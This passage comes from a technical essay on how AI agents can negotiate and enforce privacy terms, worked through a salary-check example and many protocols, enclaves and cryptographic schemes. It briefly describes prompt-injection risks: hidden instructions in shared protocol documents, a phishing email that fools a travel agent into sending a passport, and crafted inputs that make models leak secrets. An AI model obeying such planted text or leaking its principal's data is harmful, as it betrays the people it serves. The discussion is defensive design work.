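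Acceptance can go wrong even if every message arrives. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) use the example of an airline booking hotel rooms for stranded passengers. A compliance service approves the hotel's first offer, the hotel revises it, and the airline's agent accepts the revision. Each task succeeds, but nobody has checked the revised terms. In their design, every revision is a new record, and each check or acceptance includes a hash of the exact version it refers to.

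The airline also can't assume the deal is off when the hotel's deadline passes, because a confirmation may still be on its way. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore require the hotel to issue either a confirmation or a closure for each version the airline accepts, and the airline keeps the money reserved until it receives one. They have specified this part of their system but not built it. The salary check can be simpler, since neither side has to reserve anything while it waits. The relay can collect both signatures before requesting the figures.

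### Contract Net and commitment protocols

Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol in 1980 to divide work among cooperating computers. A manager announces a task, other machines bid by describing how well they could do it, and the manager awards the task to one or more of them. The announcement, bid and award resemble the first three stages above. But the machines worked towards a common goal, so Smith had no reason to hide the contents of a bid. If an employer used Contract Net to fill a vacancy, candidates would probably have to state the pay they wanted in their bids.

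Later researchers, notably Munindar Singh, defined protocols by what each party owes the others. Each such obligation, called a commitment, has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. In the salary check, the employer (the debtor) could commit to the candidate (the creditor) to delete the answer within seven days if the candidate sends a figure to the relay. Once the candidate sends the figure, the commitment becomes unconditional, and the employer violates it by failing to delete the answer in time, unless the candidate releases the employer from it. This is close to Schelling's idea of a promise as something the other party can enforce or release.

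Commitments let agents skip or reorder messages as long as they meet their obligations. They also show who has broken a promise, provided someone can observe the promised action. The candidate can't see whether the employer deleted the answer, so the commitment makes the duty clear but doesn't help the candidate detect a breach.

### Agora's protocol documents

Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets language-model agents create new protocols as they need them. The agents first negotiate in ordinary language. If they expect to repeat an exchange, they can write a protocol document that defines the messages and what they mean. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, the agents can then generate fixed routines from the document and use them to handle later requests without running a language model.

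In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), each message that uses a protocol document has three parts: the document's hash, the request, and a list of places to download the document. The receiver downloads a copy, checks that its hash matches, and stores it for next time. If the receiver rejects the protocol, it returns a standard error message. The hash identifies the document, so no central authority has to assign names.

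This would suit the salary check. The first two agents might need several messages to agree that the figures mean annual base pay before tax. Agents for other candidates and employers could then reuse the same document by sending its hash.

A matching hash shows only that both agents have the same protocol document, which they might interpret differently. Agora's three-part message also has no field for a signature showing that a principal accepted the terms. Nor does the hash show that the document is safe. A stranger could write one with hidden instructions for the model that reads it, and every copy would pass the hash check. Agents are probably safest using documents that people have reviewed, at least when exchanging secrets.

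### What A2A and AP2 leave open

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a general protocol for communication between agents. It defines the format of messages and tasks, supports conversations of several turns, and has agent cards that describe what an agent can do and how to contact it. But Eberhardt and Habiba point out that using A2A doesn't settle the commercial terms, who has authority to accept them, or what records each side must keep. For example, an employer's agent could ask for a job candidate's lowest acceptable salary in a valid A2A message, and the candidate's agent could reply "92,000" in another.

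The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, covers part of the question of authority. It defines mandates, which record what a user has authorised an agent to do in a transaction, and procedures for checking them. A shop can use a mandate to confirm that a customer authorised a purchase. But the mandate doesn't limit what the shop may learn about the customer during the negotiation, or how it may later use that information.

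Neither protocol prevents agents from adding an interaction contract. Eberhardt and Habiba already use an A2A extension to pass an agent the earlier messages in a conversation. A similar extension could attach the contract's hash to each message, and the receiving software could refuse any message without the hash. The two sides would still need to agree on the contract's format and on a relay.

### AgentVault

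vcav-io's *AgentVault*, a small open-source project, comes closest to putting all the stages together. Two agents send private information to a relay, where a language model reads both inputs and produces a short structured result. The project is aimed at tasks such as negotiation, mediation and dispute resolution. A session runs as follows.

1. Someone assembles a contract from a registry of reusable parts. The project's example combines an output schema for mediation, a policy that filters text, and a prompt program, which tells the model what to do with the inputs.
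2. The contract builder checks that the schema and policy are compatible, and computes the contract's hash.
3. The relay opens a session under that contract and receives both inputs. Neither agent sees the other's.
4. The model produces a result. The relay rejects anything that doesn't fit the schema, and the policy blocks digits and currency symbols in text fields.
5. The relay signs a receipt and discards the inputs, keeping only their hashes.

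For the salary check, the schema would permit only the two agreed answers, so there would be no free text to filter. The prompt program is a worse fit because comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model, and the company that provides the model would see both figures, even in the version of AgentVault that runs inside an enclave. The example contract also has no purpose term, so the parties would have to agree separately on what the employer may do with the answer.

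AgentVault's documentation is unusually clear about the limits of the receipt.

| Claim | Does the receipt prove it? |
|---|---|
| The relay that ran the session signed the receipt | Yes |
| The result in the receipt hasn't changed since then | Yes |
| The hashes of the contract, schema, prompt and policy are consistent | Yes |
| The relay recorded the same input that your agent sent | Yes |
| The relay ran the model it says it ran | No |
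| The relay didn't make up the result | No |
| The relay didn't read or copy the inputs | No |

A relay operator who wanted to help the employer could copy the 92,000, return "overlap" without running the model, and still issue a receipt that passes every check. vcav-io therefore labels these receipts "self-asserted". Receipts from the enclave version also include hardware evidence of which software ran. The project's *Security Policy* says the relay is meant to be run by operators its users trust, and not to be exposed to the public internet.

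The input hashes could also reveal private data. vcav-io describes each one as a standard SHA-256 hash of the input, and if a salary figure is hashed on its own, someone could easily find it by hashing likely figures until one matches. The candidate's agent should therefore include a long random number in the input.

Having someone other than the actor sign records can make them more trustworthy. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that when an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt of what it observed and encrypts it for the agent's owner. A faulty agent then can't alter the record of its own calls. In the salary check, this would let the candidate confirm what their agent sent to the relay, but not whether the relay compared the figures honestly, because nobody else observes the comparison.

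### Pact and the decision to take part

AgentVault's contract specifies what the relay will do, but an agent also needs to know whether taking part is in its principal's interest. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language meant to help with this.

Pact builds on choreographic programming, in which one program describes a whole exchange between several parties. A compiler splits it into a separate program for each party and ensures that every message has a step that receives it, so the parties can't get stuck waiting for each other. But this guarantee assumes that they will follow the program, and a self-interested agent might not.

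Pact adds three kinds of statement to a protocol. The first marks a choice, such as the price a bookseller asks. The second specifies what a party cares about, such as the quality of the book. The third marks a fact that no party chooses, such as how good the book is. These statements turn the protocol into a formal game, and each agent fills in its own beliefs about the facts and about what the others want. A buyer can therefore declare that quality matters without saying how much it would pay.

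Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver in which each agent simulates the other's reasoning to a limited depth. In the bookseller example, only the seller knows the book's quality. With no simulation, the buyer treats a high price as a strong sign of quality. A seller that anticipates this asks a high price for any book. As the depth increases, the buyer still treats price as a sign of quality, but a weaker one. The example resembles George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons", in which buyers can't distinguish good used cars from bad ones.

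A similar analysis applies to the salary check, where the employer chooses which limit to enter. Suppose again that the employer makes one final offer and would pay up to 100,000. If it enters its true limit and offers 82,000 after "overlap", it gains about 5,300 on average, counting failed hires as zero. If it can still make an offer after "no overlap", it can raise its average gain to about 7,100 by entering 75,000, then offering 75,000 after "overlap" and 87,000 after "no overlap".

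A term that bans any offer after a "no overlap" result removes this advantage. Entering 75,000 would then earn the employer only about 4,700, and no false limit would earn more than the true one. A candidate's agent that could calculate this before signing would ask for the term.

Pact can't yet be relied on for such decisions. Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary and still plan to prove that the conversion into games is correct and to add tools for finding equilibria. The result also depends on each agent's beliefs about the other, so two agents can analyse the same protocol as different games and disagree about whether it is fair.

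### Two Internet-Drafts

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 cover parts of an interaction contract. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. Both drafts are proposals by individuals, and neither is an IETF standard.

The first protocol is for automated programs that use websites. *Verifiable Data Access Contract (VDAC)* (Jovancevic, 2026) describes how a site and an agent can sign terms for access to the site's data. The site publishes a signed offer that lists the pages the agent may use, how often it may request them, and any other obligations. The agent's signed acceptance includes a hash of that offer, so the site can't substitute different terms later. The finished contract contains the full offer and acceptance, with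 both signatures.

Both sides must format the offer identically before they hash it, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash. VDAC uses a standard method for this. It also allows each side only one revision, so the longest negotiation over a published offer has four steps: the site's offer, the agent's revision, the site's revision and the agent's acceptance. Either side can refuse, and silence never counts as acceptance. The contract lists hashes of the earlier proposals so anyone can check that both sides kept to the limit. Jovancevic argues that open-ended negotiation would force sites to store too much and make it easier to overwhelm them with requests.

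After that, every request includes the contract's hash, and both sides keep signed logs that they can compare. Version 04 of the draft, dated 28 August 2026, adds a permanent history of changes to a contract's status. This version expires on 28 February 2027.

VDAC covers proposal, acceptance and records well, and its offer-and-acceptance format could be adapted for salary checks. But it has no stage for comparing secret inputs, and it doesn't interpret obligations such as "no resell". Its penalties start with a warning for the first violation. A warning may be reasonable for a program that makes thousands of requests, but a single misuse of the 92,000 figure could cost the candidate thousands a year.

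The second draft, Baur's *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (2026), focuses on disclosure. A person signs a mandate that states what an agent may do, which facts it may disclose and when its authority ends. The agent can delegate tasks to other agents but can't permit them to do more than its own mandate allows. Language models may help interpret requests or present results but must not issue mandates, authorise disclosures or sign receipts.

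A directory lists what information each service requires and leaves out services that ask for more than the person permits. A mandate can also forbid the recipient to keep the data. The draft then forbids the agent to disclose the data unless the recipient proves that it is running in an enclave. But the same part of the draft also lets software without enclave support proceed on a contractual promise, as long as it tells the user. These two rules seem to conflict, and it matters a lot which one applies when the data is something like a secret salary.

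Version 02 of PAP, dated 29 June 2026, expires on 31 December 2026.

### The salary check in PAP

PAP defines each message, so we can follow the salary check from start to finish. PAP normally has one agent disclose facts directly to another, but we adapt it so that each agent opens a separate session with a relay. Because PAP has no messages for negotiating terms, the two agents agree on the contract beforehand, sign it and give the relay its hash. The candidate's session then has 11 messages.

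| Message | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. TokenPresentation | Candidate's agent | A signed, single-use token that authorises one salary check |
| 2. TokenAccepted | Relay | A session number and a temporary public key |
| 3. SessionDidExchange | Candidate's agent | Its own temporary public key |
| 4. SessionDidAck | Relay | Confirmation |
| 5. DisclosureOffer | Candidate's agent | The contract's hash and the figure 92,000 |
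| 6. DisclosureAccepted | Relay | Confirmation |
| 7. ExecutionResult | Relay | "Overlap" |
| 8. ReceiptForCoSign | Candidate's agent | A signed receipt |
| 9. ReceiptCoSigned | Relay | The same receipt with the relay's signature |
| 10. SessionClose | Candidate's agent | A request to close |
| 11. SessionClosed | Relay | Confirmation |

The relay checks that the token is for this relay, hasn't expired, has a valid signature and hasn't been used before. If any check fails, the relay sends a rejection instead of message 2, and the session ends before the candidate has disclosed anything.

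Message 5 uses selective disclosure. Beforehand, the candidate's software attaches a different random value to each fact in their file, hashes each pair, and signs the list of hashes. To disclose the minimum salary, it sends the figure with its random value, and the relay checks that their hash is on the list. The candidate's payslips and rival job offer stay hidden, and the random values stop the relay from guessing them from their hashes. The signature shows that the figure came from the candidate's file, but not that 92,000 is the lowest salary they would accept.

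Meanwhile, the employer's agent sends 100,000 in its own session. The relay waits for both figures and confirms that both agents sent the same contract hash. If the hashes differ or one figure never arrives, it sends both agents an error, deletes what it has and closes the sessions. PAP allows either session to close early until message 7. After that, the two sides only have to sign the receipt and close normally.

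The single-use token doesn't enforce the one-session limit by itself, because the employer's software can issue another. PAP also uses new keys for every session so that nobody can link a person's activities, but this makes it harder for the relay to recognize a returning employer. The relay would need a separate way to identify employers and count their checks.

The receipt involves a similar trade-off. A PAP receipt lists the kinds of information each side disclosed, but it must not include the values or the result. It can show that the candidate disclosed a minimum salary, but not that the relay answered "overlap". Its temporary keys don't identify the candidate or the employer, so the candidate would need other evidence to prove who took part. An AgentVault receipt includes the result, which makes it more useful in a dispute. But an employer that keeps the receipt also keeps the answer,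 which the purpose term requires it to delete. To avoid this, the receipt could instead contain a hash of the answer combined with a long random number that only the candidate keeps. The candidate could then prove the answer later, and the employer's copy wouldn't reveal it.

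## Enforcement: who or what keeps the parties to the terms

A signed receipt can help the candidate prove a breach afterwards, but it doesn't stop the employer from committing one. The parties could rely on five things to enforce the terms, and each requires them to trust something different.

| Basis | How it enforces the terms | What the parties have to trust | Main weakness in the salary check |
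|---|---|---|---|
| Relay operator | It receives both figures and returns only the answer | The operator's honesty and security | The operator can read and copy both figures |
| Enclave | It runs an agreed program and hides the figures from the machine's owner | The chip maker and the agreed program | Flaws in the hardware can leak the figures |
| Cryptographic computation | Both sides compute the answer together from scrambled figures | Mathematical assumptions and the software | It is too slow to run a language model |
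| Proof checker | It blocks any action that comes without a proof that the action respects the terms | The checker, the descriptions of the tools and the agent's isolation | It controls only the actions that pass through it |
| Law and reputation | They make a breach costly afterwards | Courts, and the chance that someone notices the breach | The candidate can rarely detect misuse |

The parties can combine these mechanisms. For example, a relay could run inside an enclave while a legal agreement covers how the employer uses the answer. Once a recruiter has read "overlap" on a screen, only law and reputation can discourage them from using it to set the offer.

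An ordinary relay is the easiest to set up but requires the most trust in one company. According to AgentVault's documentation, a signed receipt can't show that the operator didn't copy the inputs. A busy relay would also handle enough salary figures to make it worth bribing the operator or hacking the system.

### A language model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a machine learning model could do the relay's job, an arrangement it calls a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Its first example is the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

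1. The model, such as Google's open model Gemma.
2. The prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise.
3. The input limits. Here, A and B must both be 32-bit whole numbers.
4. The output limits. The model may answer only "first" or "second".

The salary check is almost the same problem, although its prompt would have to say that equal figures overlap. The input limits matter as well as the output limits, because an employer that could enter text instead of a number could tell the model to answer "overlap" only if the minimum is an odd number of thousands.

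The environment must be stateless, so that the model retains nothing between sessions. It must also have explicit information flow control, which fixes in advance what can enter and leave, and lets the parties verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in place. The model itself must be trustworthy and capable of the task.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate these properties with an imaginary chip that has the model built into it. The parties could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a box that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. Real hardware in 2025 achieved this only partly. The enclaves on Nvidia's H100 processors could not guarantee a clean memory, so operators might have to switch the machine off and on between users.

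Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their system's guarantees are weaker than cryptography's. A cryptographic protocol comes with a proof based on a hard mathematical problem, while nobody can prove that a model will interpret a request in ordinary language as the parties intended. They also consider the millionaires' problem an unlikely use for the system, because cryptography already solves it fairly easily.

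The researchers also found that a model can be bad at exact work. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks, with each point in one of three colours, and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the networks where none did. That model dates from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, but even then it was better at writing code for the check than at doing the check itself.

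A model is more useful when nobody can write the question as a formula. In one of their examples, two research groups want to know whether they are working on the same idea. Each group submits descriptions of its projects, and the environment returns only yes or no. An employer could similarly ask whether a candidate's confidential past work is relevant to a secret product.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version that ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave spanning an Intel processor and an H100. In one test, one party supplied a document containing sensitive details and others asked questions about it. The enclave hid the computation from the machine's owner, but it couldn't stop the model from putting secrets in its answers. The unmodified models revealed the details in 59% to 100% of answers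 to questions the researchers designed to extract them.

Adding two defences cut the leakage to between 1% and 3% and left the answers nearly as accurate as before. The first was to train the models to withhold the details even when an attacker disturbed the models' internal calculations. The second was to have another model check each answer and rewrite it if it leaked anything. Answering a question took 2 to 3 seconds, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4.

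The true leakage is probably higher, because software labelled the sensitive details and the researchers didn't count leaks of any it missed. These defences make sense for questions that need a free-text answer. If one of two fixed words is enough, an output schema gives much firmer protection.

### What attestation proves

Before the candidate's software sends 92,000 to an enclave, it needs to check what the enclave is running. Remote attestation does this in four steps.

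1. The candidate's software sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The hardware hashes the program in the enclave and signs the hash together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The candidate's software checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
4. If everything matches, the software encrypts the figure so that only that enclave can read it.

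The random number stops the machine's owner from replaying an old attestation after changing the program. Duddu and He extend the method to individual answers. Their enclave signs hashes of the model, the prompt, the inputs and the output, so a party can check that the agreed model produced a particular answer. Hashing the model took about a minute at startup, and after that attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time.

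A matching hash doesn't show that the program is safe. Both sides can check a short comparison program by reading it, but nobody can check a model's weights that way, so attesting a model shows only that it is the one the parties chose.

Verifying a closed model in an enclave is difficult because the parties need the weights and the surrounding code to know which hash to expect, and companies often keep these secret. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that enclaves effectively restrict users to open models. But an attacker can study an open model for as long as they like to find inputs that fool it. One workaround is to have an open model inspect the secret code inside the enclave and report whether the code breaks the user's conditions. This gives only a soft guarantee, because the inspecting model can make mistakes.

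Enclaves can also leak data through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its duration, power use or electromagnetic signals. Suppose a program compares the two salaries digit by digit in binary and stops at the first difference. An observer could infer from a longer run that the figures are close together. The program can prevent this by always checking every digit. Similarly, a model takes longer to write longer answers, so Duddu and He made every response the same length.

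Their work doesn't cover attacks on the enclave hardware. This omission is serious if the machine's owner is also the adversary, because the owner can measure and tamper with the machine without time pressure. Letting the employer host the enclave in the salary check would therefore be unwise.

An enclave also can't protect anything that leaves it. If the candidate's agent runs in an enclave but calls a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider receives the whole prompt. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that this happens even if a checker approves every action the agent takes. The parties can accept the provider as a recipient, run the model inside the protected environment, or keep the secret out of the prompt, which suits the salary check.

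### Whether agents respond to the evidence

An agent negotiating in an enclave should speak freely if the enclave is real and stay guarded if it isn't. Bottazzi and Park conclude from 2,000 replies by inventors' agents that current models detect danger much more reliably than they recognise safety.

Models disclosed less after a failed attestation check than when they were only told that the enclave existed. The reduction ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less.

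The models also differed in what led them to disclose more. Grok 3 disclosed almost the same amount when an enclave was only claimed, but 60% more when the check passed. GPT-5.2 already disclosed more after the claim alone, and the successful check added only 4%.

Repeating this simulated test in a real enclave would be awkward, because a working enclave would hide the replies that the researchers need to score. The inventor would mainly lose a deal by being too cautious, but could lose the invention by trusting an unsupported claim.

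### Computing on scrambled figures

Secure multi-party computation needs neither a relay nor an enclave. The best-known method for two parties is the garbled circuit, which developed from Andrew Yao's work on the millionaires' problem in the 1980s.

To apply it to the salary check, each side first counts how many thousands its figure is above 64,000. The candidate's 92,000 becomes 28, or 011100 in binary, and the employer's 100,000 becomes 36, or 100100.

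1. The employer's software writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logic gates. It gives every wire two random keys, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1. It then encrypts each gate's table so that the keys for the inputs unlock only the correct key for the output.
2. It sends the candidate's software the encrypted circuit and the keys for 100100. These keys look random, so they don't reveal the employer's figure.
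3. The candidate's software gets the keys for 011100 by oblivious transfer. This technique delivers one key from each pair without showing the employer which one.
4. The candidate's software works through the gates and ends up with one final key. The employer's software has supplied a way to look up whether that key means "overlap" or "no overlap".
5. The candidate's software sends the final key back. It can't fake the other answer, because it never had the other key.

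Neither side sees the other's figure, and no third party sees anything, but the basic version assumes that both sides follow the steps. A dishonest employer could send a circuit that computes something else. Stronger versions make the employer show that the circuit is correct, which takes more computation. The candidate also learns the result first and could disconnect before sending it to the employer.

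Shumailov and colleagues say that small circuits like this one probably take less computation to run than a language model. The computation grows with the size of the circuit, and a language model would need an enormous one. Duddu and He cite a cryptographic system that takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 30-token reply would take two and a half hours, compared with a few seconds in their enclave. Cryptography is therefore practical for comparing the salaries but not for negotiating the rest of the job offer.

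Companies have started to offer multi-party computation and enclave attestation to agents. Silence Laboratories' *Introducing AP3* describes an open-source extension to the A2A protocol that supports both.

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses cryptography to stop the wrong recipient from reading data, on the assumption that a language model will sometimes send data to the wrong place. The system has three levels.

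| Level | What the other agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unencrypted data | Product details from a customer-service agent |
| 2 | A stored item, encrypted for people with permission to read it | An employee's salary, encrypted for their manager |
| 3 | A calculated result, encrypted for people with permission to read every item used in it | A comparison between companies' private results |

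Suppose an HR agent confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and has Aaron's salary sent to Aron's manager, Alice. At level 2, a program outside the model has already encrypted the salary for Aaron's manager, so Alice can't read it. The agent has failed at its task, but Aaron's salary is still private.

The rule at level 3 blocks a less direct kind of leak. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. Whose salary she got back would reveal whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The rule prevents her from reading either answer because the result depends on Charlie's salary.

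The same rule would make the salary check useless. No one has permission to read both 92,000 and 100,000, so neither side could read the answer "overlap". Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for approved programs that have their own rules about who may read the output, so the candidate and the employer would still need to agree on a fixed comparison program and on who receives its answer.

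The researchers ran 914 tests, including 144 scenarios scored for each of four kinds of ordinary error. The agents completed the task correctly about 84% of the time. Correctness fell to 48% when a chain of agents had to route data to the right recipient, and to zero in 12 tests based on real data-theft attacks. Encryption kept private data from leaking in every test, including those 12.

That perfect privacy score depends on every item having the right label. When the researchers removed labels, the system stopped in all 120 tests without releasing anything. But it can't detect a wrong label, so if someone marks the candidate's minimum as readable by recruiters, recruiters can read it.

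Level 3 normally lets the agent doing the calculation see the unencrypted data. The system can avoid this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the agent calculate without decrypting the data. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers this way took about 150 seconds on a machine with four virtual processors. An employer could tolerate that for an annual pay survey, but probably not for thousands of quick checks.

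### A proof before every action

Agents also send emails, make bookings and spend money, and encryption alone doesn't keep those actions within the agreed terms. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes requiring an agent to prove, before each action, that the action can't break the contract. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

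In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment.

- The agency's agent may commit no more than €2,000 in total, including fees.
- Only the designated consulate may receive the passport.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can measure how good a hotel is, so the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract. Here the expert is a specific model with a specific prompt, and it rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if asked again about the same hotel and evidence. It also holds the passport, and it keeps the agency's €300 fee in escrow until the work is finished.

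The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets 5 both times. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900.

Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent falls for it, but the Airlock blocks the transfer because the recipient isn't the consulate, a check that works without identifying the email as an attack. The agent also tries and fails to collect its fee while the visa is still pending. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30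 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove. Each tool comes with a model of everything that could happen when the agent uses it, and the agent must prove that every state the action could lead to satisfies the contract. Because some information is hidden from the agent, the proof must cover every starting state the agent can't rule out. It must also cover any changes to prices and bookings that may occur while the agent prepares the proof.

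For example, if the agent has already committed €900, a booking that can cost at most €1,000 brings the total to no more than €1,900, so the agent can prove that it stays within budget. A booking that could cost €1,200 might bring the total to €2,100, so no proof exists. The agent writes its proofs in Lean. The Airlock can stay simple because it only has to check them, which is easy even when finding a proof is hard.

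*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that the clauses hold from when the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. It also proves that settlement begins only when the job is complete, and that either settlement or termination begins by the deadline. It doesn't prove that the agent will arrange the trip or that a bank will complete the payment. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the software and the world.

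| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent book an unrated hotel |
| The tool models cover everything the tools can do | A booking triggers a fee that the model left out |
| The Airlock runs as specified | It checks one booking but carries out another |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as booked |
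| The clauses express what the parties want | The hotels are in three distant cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds another way into the mailbox |

None of these assumptions concerns the honesty of the agency's agent, so the family doesn't have to inspect or trust it. The paper recommends recording who is responsible for each assumption before the parties sign. For example, a payment company might be responsible for its fee limits, and the Airlock's provider for keeping the agent isolated.

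The paper doesn't test whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action would be safe. A hotel might also write its description to win a high rating from the expert, and the proof checker would accept that rating.

In the salary check, an Airlock could allow the candidate's agent to send 92,000 only to the relay. The agent then couldn't disclose the figure to the employer's agent, however persuasive the request. A similar contract could let the employer's agent send "overlap" only to the interview calendar.

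### Who is liable after a breach

Because an AI agent has no legal personality, a candidate would have to sue the people or companies behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, also from 2024, a US court allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. A candidate may therefore have a claim against both the employer and the supplier of the recruiting software.

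An agent's deployer probably can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. In negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable even if the exact way it happened was not. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions already put deployers on notice. The same reasoning would apply to agents revealing secrets, which researchers have documented many times.

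It is less clear whether deployers should face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Strict liability would help a job candidate who can't see how the employer tested its agent. But according to the paper, companies might stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Developers' duties are also unsettled. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

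To enforce the terms in court, the candidate has to know whom to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorized it. Temporary keys like those in PAP make that person harder to identify. An interaction contract should therefore identify the legal person behind each agent, or let a trusted party reveal that identity in a dispute.

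The candidate also needs evidence of a breach. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that a contract could pay compensation automatically from a deposit when records show a failure, such as a mismatch between payment instructions and bank statements. But no record will reliably show what influenced a recruiter's judgement.

Reputation also depends on detection, because other candidates can't avoid an employer they don't know is dishonest. It is probably more effective against a relay operator, whose business depends on keeping secrets and who could lose thousands of customers after one public leak. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, language models cooperated much less under reputation than under contracts with automatic payments, even though the software detected every action.

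If the candidate sues and wins, a court can order the employer to make up the lost pay, but it can't make the recruiter forget the candidate's minimum. Some disclosures cause harm that money can't repair. One of the privacy rules that Karthikeyan and colleagues considered for their tests keeps the addresses of domestic violence victims confidential. If an agent gives such an address to the abuser, the victim may be attacked or have to move again. An agent holding that kind of data needs a mechanism that prevents the disclosure, even if it slows or stops the exchange.

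## What negotiating the terms reveals

An agent can follow its disclosure policy perfectly and still reveal secrets before either side signs the contract. Agents usually know their principals' secrets before they negotiate, partly because they need them to judge which terms are acceptable. The terms an agent proposes, the terms it refuses and the time it takes can therefore depend on those secrets, and the counterparty can observe all three.

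Suppose the employer's agent proposes an extra term capping the job's pay at 80,000. The candidate's agent knows its principal's minimum is 92,000, so it sees no point in the salary check and refuses. An agent whose principal would accept 75,000 would have agreed. The employer therefore learns as much as it would from a salary check with a cap of 80,000, but no session has started, so the one-session limit doesn't apply. The employer could then claim to have found more money and propose 95,000.

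Delays can also reveal private information. If an agent accepts most clauses within seconds but takes an hour over the one about medical records, it has probably stopped to consult its principal.

### What a single request can reveal

Imagine 1,000 candidates, of whom 100 have a medical matter to protect. Their agents can ask for a clause that stops the employer from seeking medical information. Of the 100, 80 ask for it. So do 45 of the other 900, perhaps because they value privacy in general. The employer receives 125 requests, and 80 of them come from candidates with a medical matter. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

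P(medical matter, given a request) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

One request for the clause therefore raises the probability that a candidate has a medical matter from 10% to 64%. Only 20 of the 875 candidates who don't ask have a medical matter, so not asking lowers the probability to 2.3%. If every contract contains the clause, nobody has to ask for it, and the probability stays at 10%.

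The result depends on how much more often one group asks than the other. Candidates with a medical matter are 16 times as likely to ask, so a request multiplies the odds that a candidate has one by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9. If both groups asked equally often, a request would leave the odds at 1:9.

The clause can't undo this, because it binds the employer only once both sides have signed. By then the employer has already drawn its conclusion without seeing any medical information.

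### Sensitive policies in automated trust negotiation

Computer scientists first studied this problem in automated trust negotiation, in which software for two strangers builds trust by exchanging digital credentials. A credential is a signed statement about someone, such as a student ID or a pharmacy licence. For each credential, each side sets an access control policy that states what the other side must prove before receiving it. For example, an online pharmacy might ask Alice for a prescription and a credit card, and her software might first ask the pharmacy for its licence.

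To negotiate efficiently, the two sides often tell each other their policies. *Limiting the Disclosure of Access Control Policies during Automated Trust Negotiation* (Seamons, Winslett and Yu, 2001) showed that the policies can be sensitive too. In one of its examples, a web page lets anyone with a Microsoft or IBM employee ID access a project's documents. Anyone who reads that policy can guess that the two companies are working together.

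Seamons and colleagues analysed two strategies that protect policies. In the first, the parties never disclose their policies directly. This strategy runs quickly, but the parties may disclose more credentials than necessary because they can't see each other's policies. In the second, each party discloses a relevant policy once the other has earned access to it, which can reduce the number of credentials disclosed.

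They also proposed revealing a policy in layers. An insurer with an offer for certain graduate students could ask for proof of graduate status first, and mention its conditions on age and grades only to people who provide it. Yu and Winslett (2003), in *A Unified Scheme for Resource Protection in Automated Trust Negotiation*, point out that this doesn't work for the Microsoft and IBM project. If the first layer asks for any employee ID, anyone with a job can read the second layer.

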